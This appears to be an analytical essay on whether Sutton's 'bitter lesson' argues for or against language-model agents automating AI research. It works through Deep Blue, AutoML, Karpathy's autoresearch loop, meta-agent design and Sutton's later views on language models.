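# Whether the bitter lesson counts for or against language-model automation of AI research

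## The bitter lesson, AutoML and research agents

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued that, in the long run, general methods that exploit growing computation, chiefly search and learning, outperform methods that have researchers' knowledge of a problem built into them. His examples were games, speech and vision. Readers have since applied this claim to the question of whether language models will take over AI research itself, and have reached opposite conclusions.

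Some people take Sutton's essay as a reason to doubt that language models will automate AI research. During the 2010s, researchers wrote programs that design neural networks automatically, an approach called AutoML (automated machine learning). The doubters argue that the field gained far more from training larger models than from anything those programs found, and they expect the same to be true of what language-model agents discover. Others think the essay supports automation, because the agents are themselves products of learning on a huge scale and the human researcher's intuition is the hand-built component they will displace. Judging between these views requires care about what Sutton claimed and what the agents do.

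### What Sutton argued

Sutton's argument starts from the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this trend as a generalization of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten. Yet Sutton says researchers have mostly worked as though the computation available to their systems were constant, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, however, massively more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

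He bases the lesson on four historical observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher personally. In the long run, it plateaus and even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. He calls the success bitter because it comes at the expense of the approach that people preferred.

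Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive, deep search of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that drew on human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly. They objected that brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and it was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game, and all of it proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. Learning also mattered in Go, where programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is for a player.

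Sutton's speech example begins with a competition sponsored in the 1970s by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer a hidden sequence (the words) from an observed one (the sound), and did much more computation. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades statistics and computation came to dominate all of natural language processing. Deep learning continued this trend by relying even less on human knowledge. In vision, early methods searched for edges, "generalized cylinders" or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Modern networks use only convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and a few invariances. These still involve some human design, though much less than the earlier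 methods, and Sutton does not discuss it.

Sutton draws two morals. The first is that general-purpose methods are powerful because they keep improving as computation grows, and only search and learning seem to scale arbitrarily in this way. The second is that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or symmetry, and build in only the "meta-methods" that can find such things. The essay ends by distinguishing systems that contain what people have discovered from "agents that can discover like we can". This distinction is why the essay bears on research automation. Engineers who copied a network design that a program found in 2018 into their next model were building in a discovery, whereas a language model that proposes and tests designs could count as an agent that discovers.

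Much of the later dispute concerns points on which the essay is less sweeping than its reputation suggests. Sutton says that methods which exploit computation are "ultimately" the most effective, but apart from the remark about research projects, he doesn't say when. He also grants that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but says they tend to conflict in practice for three reasons: time spent on one is not spent on the other, people become psychologically committed to one approach, and human knowledge tends to complicate a method until general techniques can no longer make good use of it. These are tendencies of researchers and their code, so a team that avoided them could combine human knowledge and computation without contradicting the essay. Some of Sutton's later comments on language models don't help the people who cite him in support of those models.

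### Nielsen's objection and the case of Deep Blue

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer who calls himself an "interested non-expert outsider" in this debate, argues that the chess example is less clean than Sutton made it. Deep Blue searched roughly 200 million positions a second on custom chips, but it also judged those positions by about 8,000 features. Many of these rested on deep knowledge of chess, and some on expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. For example, a rook is worth more on a file with no pawns in its way, but Deep Blue's builders counted a file as half open if the blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn. They later described this refinement as critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid whose success came from both search and expert knowledge.

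The machine's builders support him on the facts. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attributed its success to both computation and chess knowledge. The factors they listed include a single-chip chess search engine, massive parallelism and a strong emphasis on search extensions (looking further ahead along selected lines), as well as a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

A defender of Sutton can reply that every serious chess program of the time contained chess knowledge, so knowledge alone cannot explain why Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Its designers had bet on speed from early on. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his original goals with the earlier machine Deep Thought was to see what would happen if he made a chess machine like the existing Belle run perhaps a thousand times faster. The team estimated that each tenfold increase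 in speed would add 200 Elo points, a lead that lets the stronger player expect about three points out of four. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add 600 points.

Later data support the estimate. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected the records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in the programs' strength, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms.

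The 88% is weaker support than it looks. It is a correlation over six decades in which machines and algorithms improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a contrary finding, that a modern chess algorithm running on a single ordinary computer from 1994 would have reached Kasparov's level several years before Deep Blue did with vastly more hardware. But old programs also play much better on new machines. A defender of the bitter lesson can answer that programmers may well have needed the faster machines to find and tune the better algorithms. That is plausible, but it differs from Sutton's claim because it gives computation a role in discovering methods as well as in running them, and the discovery role may be the larger one for AI research.

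The better defence is to concede that Deep Blue was a hybrid and point to what came next. Sutton's second observation is that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so he would expect a hybrid to win in 1997. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, with no hand-made features. Nielsen accepts that this supports Sutton, but objects to the word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred and so gives no guidance for the next five or ten. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997 because too little computing power was available.

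This part of the objection seems right, and the essay offers the defender no good answer to it. Nielsen adds that Sutton's examples are selective. Nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators by deep learning, and human insight into algorithms has improved the factoring of whole numbers far more than faster chips have. He ends by treating the bitter lesson as a heuristic to keep in mind when examining the evidence case by case.

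### AutoML, architecture search and hyperparameter optimization

AutoML covers any program that chooses a model's design, settings or training rule in place of a person. Someone training a network to recognize road signs must decide how many layers it should have, how they connect, how large a step to take at each update of the weights, and when to stop. Traditionally, people make these choices by trial and error. An AutoML program does this itself by training a candidate, scoring it on data not used in training, and using the score to choose the next one.

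Neural architecture search is the branch of AutoML that looks for network designs. Elsken and colleagues' survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) calls it the automation of architecture engineering and divides every method into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program may consider. The search strategy determines which design to try next. Performance estimation scores each design, and the obvious way to do that, training the design in full, is expensive. White and colleagues' survey, also titled *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), draws on a thousand papers and describes cheaper substitutes, such as training a network briefly and extrapolating its learning curve.

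Mathematically, the task has two levels. Let S be the search space. At the inner level, ordinary training finds the weights w(A) that minimize the training loss for each architecture A in S. At the outer level, the search minimizes V(A, w(A)) over all A in S, where V is the loss on separate validation data. Each outer evaluation therefore requires a full training run.

The search can only find architectures in S, and a person decides what S includes. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) explains that building in prior knowledge of good architectures makes the search easier, but that there is usually a trade-off between efficiency and diversity. NAS is an awkward case for the bitter lesson because it relies on search, one of Sutton's two favoured methods, but uses human knowledge to limit what can be searched.

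Hyperparameter optimization is the automatic tuning of a model's numerical training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each update), the number of examples per update and the strength of various penalties. The search space is typically a list of these settings with a permitted range for each. A classical method such as CMA-ES draws a batch of settings at random from a bell-shaped distribution, trains with each, and shifts the distribution towards those that did best. It uses no knowledge of what the settings mean. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira et al., 2026) compares tuning within a fixed list of settings with letting a language model edit the training program's source code. A model that edits the code can add or remove settings as well as change their values.

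### How a research agent works

A research agent is a language model that proposes, codes, runs and assesses machine-learning experiments in a loop. The simplest well-known example is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla. *autoresearch* gives an agent a small but real set-up for training a language model on a single graphics processor, and leaves it to experiment overnight.

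Of the three files that matter, one prepares the data and contains the code that evaluates the result, and the agent may not change it. The agent may change anything in the second, train.py, which holds the model, the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights) and the training loop. The human edits the third, program.md, which holds plain-language instructions for the agent. Karpathy says the researcher no longer writes the Python code and instead programs the instructions that organize the research.

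In each experiment, the agent reads the training code and forms a hypothesis, such as that a deeper network or a different learning rate would help. It edits train.py to test the hypothesis and starts a training run, which stops after exactly five minutes whatever the agent has changed. If the run's single score has improved, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred a night. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reuses this set-up and gives the remaining rules in its task instructions: the agent may not install new software or alter the data, and a run that crashes or runs out of memory counts as a failure unless the cause is an obvious bug that the agent can fix quickly.

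The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) defines it as the model's cross-entropy summed over all the tokens in the validation text, divided by the text's length in bytes and by the natural logarithm of 2. The cross-entropy for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A lower score is better. Counting per byte instead of per token makes the comparison fair between models that cut text into tokens of different lengths. A long token is harder to guess but covers more text, so a per-token score would change with the vocabulary even if the model had learned nothing new.

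The fixed time limit makes runs on one machine comparable with each other. But as Karpathy acknowledges, the loop finds the best model for that machine in five minutes, and results do not carry over to other hardware. A separate question, central to the bitter lesson, is whether a change that wins at five minutes still wins in a three-month training run. VentureBeat reported that one user asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. After hundreds of trials against the same text, some edits will survive because they happen to suit that text.

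In *'The Karpathy Loop'*, an article for Fortune, Kahn (2026) reported that critics said Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of AutoML. The critics are right that the structure is similar, since it has all three parts of architecture search: the space of possible edits to train.py, a strategy for choosing the next edit, and a five-minute run as the performance estimate. The first two parts differ in content. The space includes nearly every program that fits in the file and finishes in time. The strategy is a language model that can read research papers and give a reason for its next attempt, whereas AutoML systems, in Kahn's description, tend to depend on random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy replied that the architecture search of earlier years was "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments. He is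 not a neutral judge, and only direct comparison can show how much the difference matters in practice.

People still design much of the system. A person chose the file, the time limit, the score and the instructions. In more elaborate systems, the scaffold, the hand-written program that organizes a language model's search, memory and tools, can be many thousands of lines long. As Kahn notes, the loop also improves a different and much smaller model, not the agent itself. Karpathy, however, expects the leading laboratories to do the same with their own systems. They would let swarms of agents tune small models, then move the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones.

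### Automation and acceleration

People who argue about research agents often conflate automation, in which machines do the research, with acceleration, in which AI progress becomes faster as a result. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, which they divide into having and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation ranges from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI agents that do everything. They treat the extent of automation and the pace of AI progress as two quantities to track, though some of their proposed metrics serve for both. They also note that little data exists on the consequences of automation, as opposed to its extent.

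Even extensive automation may produce only a limited speedup. Suppose that half the time in a project goes on writing code and half on waiting for training runs. Agents that wrote the code instantly would automate all the programming but only double the project's speed, however capable they became. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list slow processes such as training runs as one of four frictions that can keep automation from accelerating research. The others are diminishing returns as the easy ideas run out, the computation that experiments need, and tasks that resist automation. They nonetheless think that automation could overcome all four and set off a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate without needing more hardware.

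Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate thresholds for accelerating and automating AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google asks for stricter security at the automation threshold. A model could reach either threshold without the other, for example by speeding up human researchers without replacing any of them, or by replacing a team without working any faster than the team did.

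Sutton's bitter lesson compares methods, so it applies fairly directly to whether a learned system will come to do research better than people and their hand-written procedures. Applying it to the speed of progress requires a further premise about how much new ideas contribute when computation is growing anyway. Someone could accept that agents will do nearly all AI research and still think, based on Sutton's argument, that the research matters less than the hardware.

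There is now plenty of evidence that AI research is being automated, but acceleration is harder to establish. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that the next few years would include a two-year period with as much AI progress as 2018 to 2024. Even assuming that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters' estimate was only 18%. More recent testimony supports acceleration. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, said in an interview published on 29 November 2026 that AI's help in building its successors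 was a major factor in its growing capabilities. He is well placed to know, but he also has a commercial interest in promoting the laboratory's models.

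## The case against and the case for, premise by premise

People who cite the bitter lesson in this debate usually do so in a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims they are making. Writing out the premises shows that the two sides are partly arguing about different questions. The case against is mostly about how much research on algorithms matters, while the case for is mostly about who will do that research.

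### The case against

The argument runs as follows:

1. AutoML programs found new network designs and training settings, and larger models soon made those findings unimportant.
2. Language-model agents find the same kind of thing, namely changes to a model's design and training that improve a score.
3. The computation available for training will keep growing.
4. Therefore, larger models will make the agents' findings unimportant too, and automating AI research will matter little.

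The comparison with AutoML and the appeal to Sutton tend to come from different people. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the comparison in *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay on why he expects no runaway acceleration. When he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, there was "immense hype" about AutoML. Its proponents hoped to find new architectures and settings with techniques such as Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. Lambert says the hype "never translated into changing my job". He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers any time soon, because those researchers mainly supply intuition and an ability to manage complexity.

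Lambert worries that agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers watch many measures at once and get many ideas to work together. This objection to full automation would stand even if computation stopped growing. Lambert doesn't mention Sutton or say that bigger models overtook AutoML's findings.

### Pandey on computation and energy

In *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously* (2025), Rohan Pandey appeals directly to Sutton and never mentions AutoML. He complains that AI researchers still work on algorithms, architecture and data as if nobody had discovered scaling laws, which describe how a model's error predictably falls as its size, data and computation grow. He thinks it has been clear since that discovery that more computation and energy are the most reliable way to advance AI.

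Many people at the leading laboratories hope that AI will write a better version of itself, which will write a better one still. Pandey replies that the idea of endless self-improvement through algorithms "forgets the Bitter Lesson and that research is compute-bound". As evidence, he suggests starting a few agents on experiments in pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, and seeing how quickly the H100s (Nvidia's AI chips) run out.

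Pandey does not conclude that self-improvement is hopeless. He wants AI to work on computation and energy, where the obstacles lie in physical science. One example is the search for a high-temperature superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance and does not need extreme cooling. A language model trained on a great deal of condensed-matter physics proposes a material, and a simulation or robotic laboratory finds the temperature below which it superconducts. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward, pushes the model's next proposals towards materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. Pandey says the idea grew out of his time at OpenAI in early 2025, when its reinforcement-learning team was exhausting its training tasks every few weeks and he began to wonder what the most valuable task would be.

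Periodic Labs, Pandey's employer, pursues this. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* describes a company that pairs AI scientists with autonomous laboratories, mainly to find a high-temperature superconductor. The company had raised $300 million by October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Pandey's essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there. His interest in the company doesn't make him wrong, but his only evidence that research on algorithms is the worse investment is the remark about running out of chips.

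The claim that research is compute-bound also does not follow from the bitter lesson. Sutton complained that researchers treat computation as fixed when it is growing fast, while Pandey complains that there isn't enough of it. Both may be right, since demand can grow faster than supply, but the shortage needs its own evidence. A shortage would also hold back human researchers, who need the same chips. Good judgement about which experiments to run would become more valuable, and if agents developed better judgement than people, the shortage would be a reason to let the agents choose.

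In Pandey's plan, a language model forms the hypotheses, proposes the experiments and learns from the results. He disagrees with the leading laboratories about which problems such a system should work on. Someone who quotes him to show that language models won't automate research has therefore misread him, although he does support the narrower view that automating research on algorithms will produce less than its advocates hope.

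Even that narrower view has a problem with timing. Pandey may be right about what matters most over twenty years but wrong about the next three, because a new superconductor would have to go through manufacturing and construction before it increased the supply of computation. A better training method can be used in the next training run.

### What the case against can show

People did most of the superseded work described in Sutton's essay, from the chess knowledge to the image features. If growing computation makes discoveries unimportant, it does so whether people or language models make them. The premises of the case against therefore support the view that research on algorithms matters less than people think, but they do not show that people will keep doing it. A laboratory that believed its researchers' ideas would soon be worthless would have a good reason to replace the researchers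 with cheap agents.

The stronger conclusion could still hold only if the findings are worth so little that they don't justify the computation agents use to look for them. Laboratories would then do better to put every chip into training. But that would mean they are already making a large mistake, because they spend heavily on human research of this kind.

The argument therefore bears on acceleration and hardly at all on automation. Even on acceleration it needs care, because doubting an explosive feedback loop is a weaker claim than expecting the agents' work to matter little. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes people who reject such a loop but still agree that AI progress would speed up if AI systems worked on it.

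A second difficulty is that "overtaken" can mean two things. Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training computation needed to reach the same performance. A model trained using computation C and a method with gain g performs as well as one trained using g × C without the method. Suppose, for illustration, that g is 3 and training computation grows fourfold every year. A laboratory that ignored the method would then match today's model that uses it in ln 3 / ln 4 years, or about nine and a half months, through growth in computation alone.

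As C grows, the method becomes a smaller part of total progress since some starting date, and in this sense scale overtakes almost everything. But a rival that used the method on the larger computer would still have three times the effective computation of the laboratory that ignored it, unless g itself falls towards 1 as C grows. The number of findings also matters. Ten findings a year worth 10% each would give a factor of about 2.6 if their gains multiplied, which is not negligible beside a fourfold growth in computation. The case against therefore works only if the gains fade at larger scales, or if the agents' findings are few or their gains don't combine.

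Some discoveries have not faded. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives two examples of rare human ideas that made AI much more efficient: the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input. The transformer remained important as computers grew larger. Defenders of the case against must argue that agents will find minor adjustments but not the next transformer. This may be true, but it is a prediction about the agents' abilities that doesn't follow from the bitter lesson.

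Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, also gives a reason to doubt the contrast between scale and research. He says the field mostly advances when people take a system that works, scale up some aspect of it, see what breaks, engineer a fix and scale it again. On this account, more chips produce better models only after a great deal of debugging. So if scale drives progress, it matters who does the scaling work, and much of that work is programming of a kind that agents already do well.

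### Which side of Sutton's contrast AutoML was on

AutoML used search to turn computation into better systems. This is a problem for the case against, in which AutoML is a loser in Sutton's sense, like the chess programs full of human knowledge. Even if larger models did make AutoML's findings unimportant, the bitter lesson alone doesn't explain why, and the possible explanations have opposite implications for research agents.

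One explanation is that people had limited AutoML's search to designs they already thought promising. Human knowledge would then have held the search back, as it did in Go, and an agent that can rewrite the whole training program should do better with fewer restrictions. Another explanation is that engineers copied AutoML's fixed designs into later models, but an agent's designs are just as fixed once somebody copies them. This explanation counts more against the agents' findings than against the agents themselves, since a laboratory can run the search again whenever its models grow.

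It is also possible that laboratories achieved more by using computation to train one large model than to compare thousands of small ones. Both approaches would then exploit computation, and Sutton offers no guidance on how to divide it between them. This last explanation seems the most awkward for anyone who wants to use AutoML to illustrate the bitter lesson, because the explanation does not involve human knowledge.

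### The case for

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. As computation grows, systems that search and learn replace systems that people design by hand.
2. Language-model agents are products of large-scale learning, and they search for better methods by running experiments.
3. AI research is one more domain in which people do by hand what machines could do by search and learning.
4. Therefore, agents will take over AI research from people.

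Sutton comes close to this when he writes that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". He is writing there about how an AI system should represent the world, including space and objects. Extending his point to the design of the system's learning algorithm is natural, but he does not do so in that passage.

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, made this argument explicitly in *AI-GAs* (2019). He described how researchers first try to program a whole system by hand. When this proves too hard, they hand-code some components and use machine learning to determine how to use them. Eventually, with enough data and computation, they find that the entire system can be learned, often with better performance and easier adaptation to new problems. Computer vision had reached this point by around 2012. Clune expected the same to happen to "the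 machinery of machine learning itself".

He proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would learn the network architectures, learning algorithms and training environments that researchers now design. He cited Darwinian evolution as proof that something like this can work, since a simple process eventually produced the human mind, though it took an unfathomable amount of computation.

Clune argues that AI-generating algorithms could easily use the extra computation that coming decades will bring, and cites Sutton's observation that simple algorithms able to do this tend to win over the long haul. The argument from the history of hand design is Clune's own. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) combines the two arguments, stating that learned solutions replace manual ones as computation and data increase. It cites Clune for the first part of that claim and Sutton for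 the second.

Nearly the same sentence is now the founding thesis of the company Recursive. Recursive writes on its home page that, as computation and data grow, "hand-designed methods are replaced by AI-driven processes". It calls this a clear trend in machine learning whose logical conclusion is that self-improving AI will be the fastest path to superintelligence. The company plans to automate AI research first and other sciences afterwards. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune confirms that he is one of its founders and treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports a valuation of $4.65 billion at launch.

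Recursive intends to use open-ended algorithms, which keep an archive of varied discoveries and build on them instead of working towards one fixed goal. Clune told Der Spiegel (2026) that such algorithms "proceed in much the same way as scientists" by running an experiment, checking whether the data support the hypothesis, and choosing the next experiment accordingly.

Clune and the doubters both appeal to AutoML's record. In 2019, Clune counted architecture search among the best evidence for his trend, because a search algorithm had produced the leading networks on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard image benchmarks for which people had spent years optimizing networks by hand. He predicted that search would replace the hand design of architectures "in the years and decades to come", and compared the heavy computation it required to that of training deep networks in 2010. Hu and colleagues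 still counted AutoML as a success in 2024 because the best convolutional networks came from architecture search, but this narrower claim covers only one family of networks. If Lambert is right that AutoML left researchers' jobs as they were, architecture search, the newest item in Clune's historical trend, was a poor example of it, at least as of 2022.

### Karpathy's reply and the nature of the work

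People who think the bitter lesson supports language-model automation can stop defending AutoML and still defend language-model agents. Karpathy did so in March 2026, when he told critics of *autoresearch* that the older architecture search was useless by comparison. Kahn quotes him as citing the agent's freedom to write any code and its access to the internet.

Karpathy did not appeal to Sutton in this reply. His point weakens the claim that agents and AutoML find the same kind of thing, but does not refute it. An agent that reads papers and can write any program might find much more than a system that picks from a fixed list of layers, or it might mostly adjust learning rates. Only a record of what agents have found, not a description of how they search, can settle the question.

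Clark gives the best support for the remaining premise, that AI research is a domain like any other. He thinks most AI research consists of scaling, debugging and running variations on existing experiments, and he describes neural architecture search as an early way of automating the choice of what to vary. He suspects that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, since most of the field's progress comes from ordinary engineering. In May 2026, he estimated at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

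Clark's argument has an advantage over those that rely on the bitter lesson, because he infers what agents will do from what they can already do. He also says that if agents are confined to routine work, they can still push AI forward, but more slowly than if they had original ideas. This is a drawback, because it makes his forecast that machines will do the research compatible with much of what the doubters say about the value of the results.

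### Agents that design agents

Hu and colleagues ran a small test of the case for automation. They asked whether a language model could improve on the scaffolds that people write around other language models. Like architecture search, their method has a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The search space is any scaffold that a programmer could write in Python, and the search algorithm is a language model they call the meta agent.

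The meta agent starts with an archive of known designs. It describes a new idea in words, turns it into code, and twice reviews the design to check that it is novel. The program scores the design on validation problems, and the meta agent gets up to five attempts to repair any errors. The design and its score then go into the archive, which the meta agent reads before it tries again.

GPT-4 served as the meta agent for 25 rounds on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The designs themselves used the weaker GPT-3.5. The best design combined ideas about feedback that had first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. The discovered designs also beat the hand-written ones by 13.6 points out of 100 in reading comprehension and by 14.4 percentage points in mathematics. Designs found on one set of mathematics problems also did better than the hand-written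 ones on other sets.

As the case for automation predicts, a machine searching a very wide space outdid human designers. But people supplied a good deal of the system, including a framework of up to a hundred lines and five hand-written designs to seed the archive. The paper also lists language models' existing expertise in programming as an advantage of searching in code, so human knowledge helps to direct the search as well as set it up.

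The case against also applies to the discovered designs. Many of them make a weak model answer several times, criticize its answers and combine the best. A stronger model may need less of this help, so the next generation of models could reduce the value of the discoveries, whoever made them. The meta agent would remain useful because it could search again with the new model, which fits Sutton's distinction between discoveries and discoverers.

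*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) starts from the same reading of Sutton but questions whether meta agents live up to it. The paper examines whether a meta agent really learns from the designs it has already found, and it treats the total cost of a machine-made design as a fixed search cost plus a cost for each problem the design solves. Suppose the search costs F, the machine's design costs m per problem, and an equally good human design costs h per problem. Ignoring the human designer's fee, the search pays for itself only if m is less than h and the design handles more than F / (h − m) problems. If F is $500 and the saving is one cent per problem, the search breaks even at 50,000 problems. If the design handles fewer, the search can lose money even when the design beats human ones on a benchmark.

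### What the case for leaves open

The winning methods in Sutton's account kept improving with more computation. Language model training does too, but the research a model carries out may not. A laboratory can give its agents more computation by using a larger model, running more agents, or allowing more and longer experiments, and the returns to each could differ. Lambert expects the returns to extra agents to fall quickly. He argues that copies of similar models draw on the same distribution of ideas, so ten thousand of them will repeat one another while they wait for human supervision and for experiments to finish. If he is right, research by agents could plateau, as Sutton says hand-built knowledge does.

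Recursive's spending suggests that Pandey is at least right about the demand for chips. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) quotes an executive saying that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute", because every research loop generates the next experiment. He has an interest in saying this because he sells computing, but Recursive has agreed to pay for it. In the same announcement, Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, summarizes the company's reasoning as "AI is code, and AI can code". This leaves out the experiments, which take time and chips however fast the agents write the code.

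Scoring is another difficulty. In Go and speech recognition, success was clear and easy to measure, which is part of why search and learning worked so well there. Karpathy limits his claim about swarms of agents to metrics that are "reasonably efficient to evaluate", either directly or through a substitute that needs less compute, such as training a smaller network. Much of AI research meets this condition, but the choice of what to measure often does not. Lambert points out that users do not always find a model with a lower test loss more productive.

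Clune's 2019 paper contains a deeper version of this worry. He argued that steadily improving a score usually leads to a dead end when the goal is very ambitious, because the steps that lead to a breakthrough rarely look like progress beforehand. The microwave oven, for example, came from radar technology, and rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster would not have produced it. Clune therefore favours open-ended algorithms. His argument gives supporters of automation some reason to doubt that loops like *autoresearch*, which keep a change only if the score improves, will reach very ambitious goals. Such loops could still do a large share of the work that Clark describes.

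Finally, the case for includes no timeline. Sutton says "ultimately", and Clune thought in 2019 that hand-built AI would probably stay ahead in the "near to middle term", just as hand-designed image features were the better choice before 2012. He thought AI-generating algorithms were more likely than the manual approach to produce general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain. Someone could accept every premise and still expect human researchers to keep their jobs for another thirty years. Forecasts like Clark's depend on evidence about current systems, and the bitter lesson adds little to them.

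The two cases reach compatible conclusions, but the case against conflicts with Recursive's further claim that automated research is the fastest way to superintelligence.

### The factual premises still to test

Logic alone does not take either argument very far. The rest depends on the following claims, some of which support one side and some the other:

1. Language models are an example of general learning and not mainly a new way of building in human knowledge. Sutton has doubts about this himself. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes him as calling them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".
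2. Larger models made AutoML's discoveries unimportant. Clune's early optimism and Lambert's disappointment can't both be a fair summary of the record.
3. The gains from new algorithms shrink as training computation grows. If they hold steady or increase, the case against loses much of its force. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats the closely related matter of whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a key crux in the debate about a software intelligence explosion. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* warns that gains which depend on scale can support an argument for such an explosion or against it.
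4. Agents search better than classical AutoML methods when both have the same computation. Karpathy's reply assumes a very large difference.
5. Agents' findings go beyond the tuning that AutoML already did, survive in large models, and improve as the agents get more computation.
6. A shortage of computation for experiments limits how much faster research can go, however many agents take part. Pandey asserts this, and the size of the effect matters more than its existence.

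## Whether language models are an instance of the bitter lesson

The case for automation assumes that language models are products of general, large-scale learning. That description suits AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of its games. Language models learned from trillions of words that people wrote, so their place in Sutton's contrast is less clear. Sutton has discussed the question several times since 2025, and his answers support each case less than its proponents would like.

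### Sutton's 2025 interview

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people cite his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that whether the models are a case of the lesson is an interesting question. He said they use massive computation and will improve with more of it, up to the limits of the internet. But they are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and they improve as people add more, which "feels good" in the way his essay warned about. He expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale further. If they do, language models will be another example, like the old chess programs, of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

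Sutton objects to how language models learn as well as to where their text comes from. For him, learning from experience means acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. A model trained to predict text learns to imitate what a person did in some situation. In this training, one reply is better than another only because a person wrote it. Sutton therefore says the model has no goal, and that without a goal there is no truth for its prior knowledge to be about. He also denies that it predicts how the world will respond to it. The model will not change as a result of what a user says next.

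Patel pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton granted that a model can have a goal there, which is to find the proof, but he considered mathematics a special case because it resembles planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn how the empirical world behaves. Machine-learning research lies somewhere in between, because it happens inside computers but researchers have to train a network to find out whether a new optimizer will help.

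Sutton has also said that nothing in deep learning's algorithms makes a network generalize well to new situations, and that when a network does, it is because researchers tried different things until they found a representation that worked. If he is right, researchers are searching by hand because nobody has a good algorithm for the search. People who argue for automating research describe the job in the same way, although Sutton did not make this connection himself.

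### Imitation as a starting point

Patel agreed that most computation will eventually go into learning from experience, but asked why language models should be the wrong place to start. A model trained to imitate people gets some answers right from the beginning, and reinforcement learning can then reward those successes. A network with random weights would almost never write a working training program, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from.

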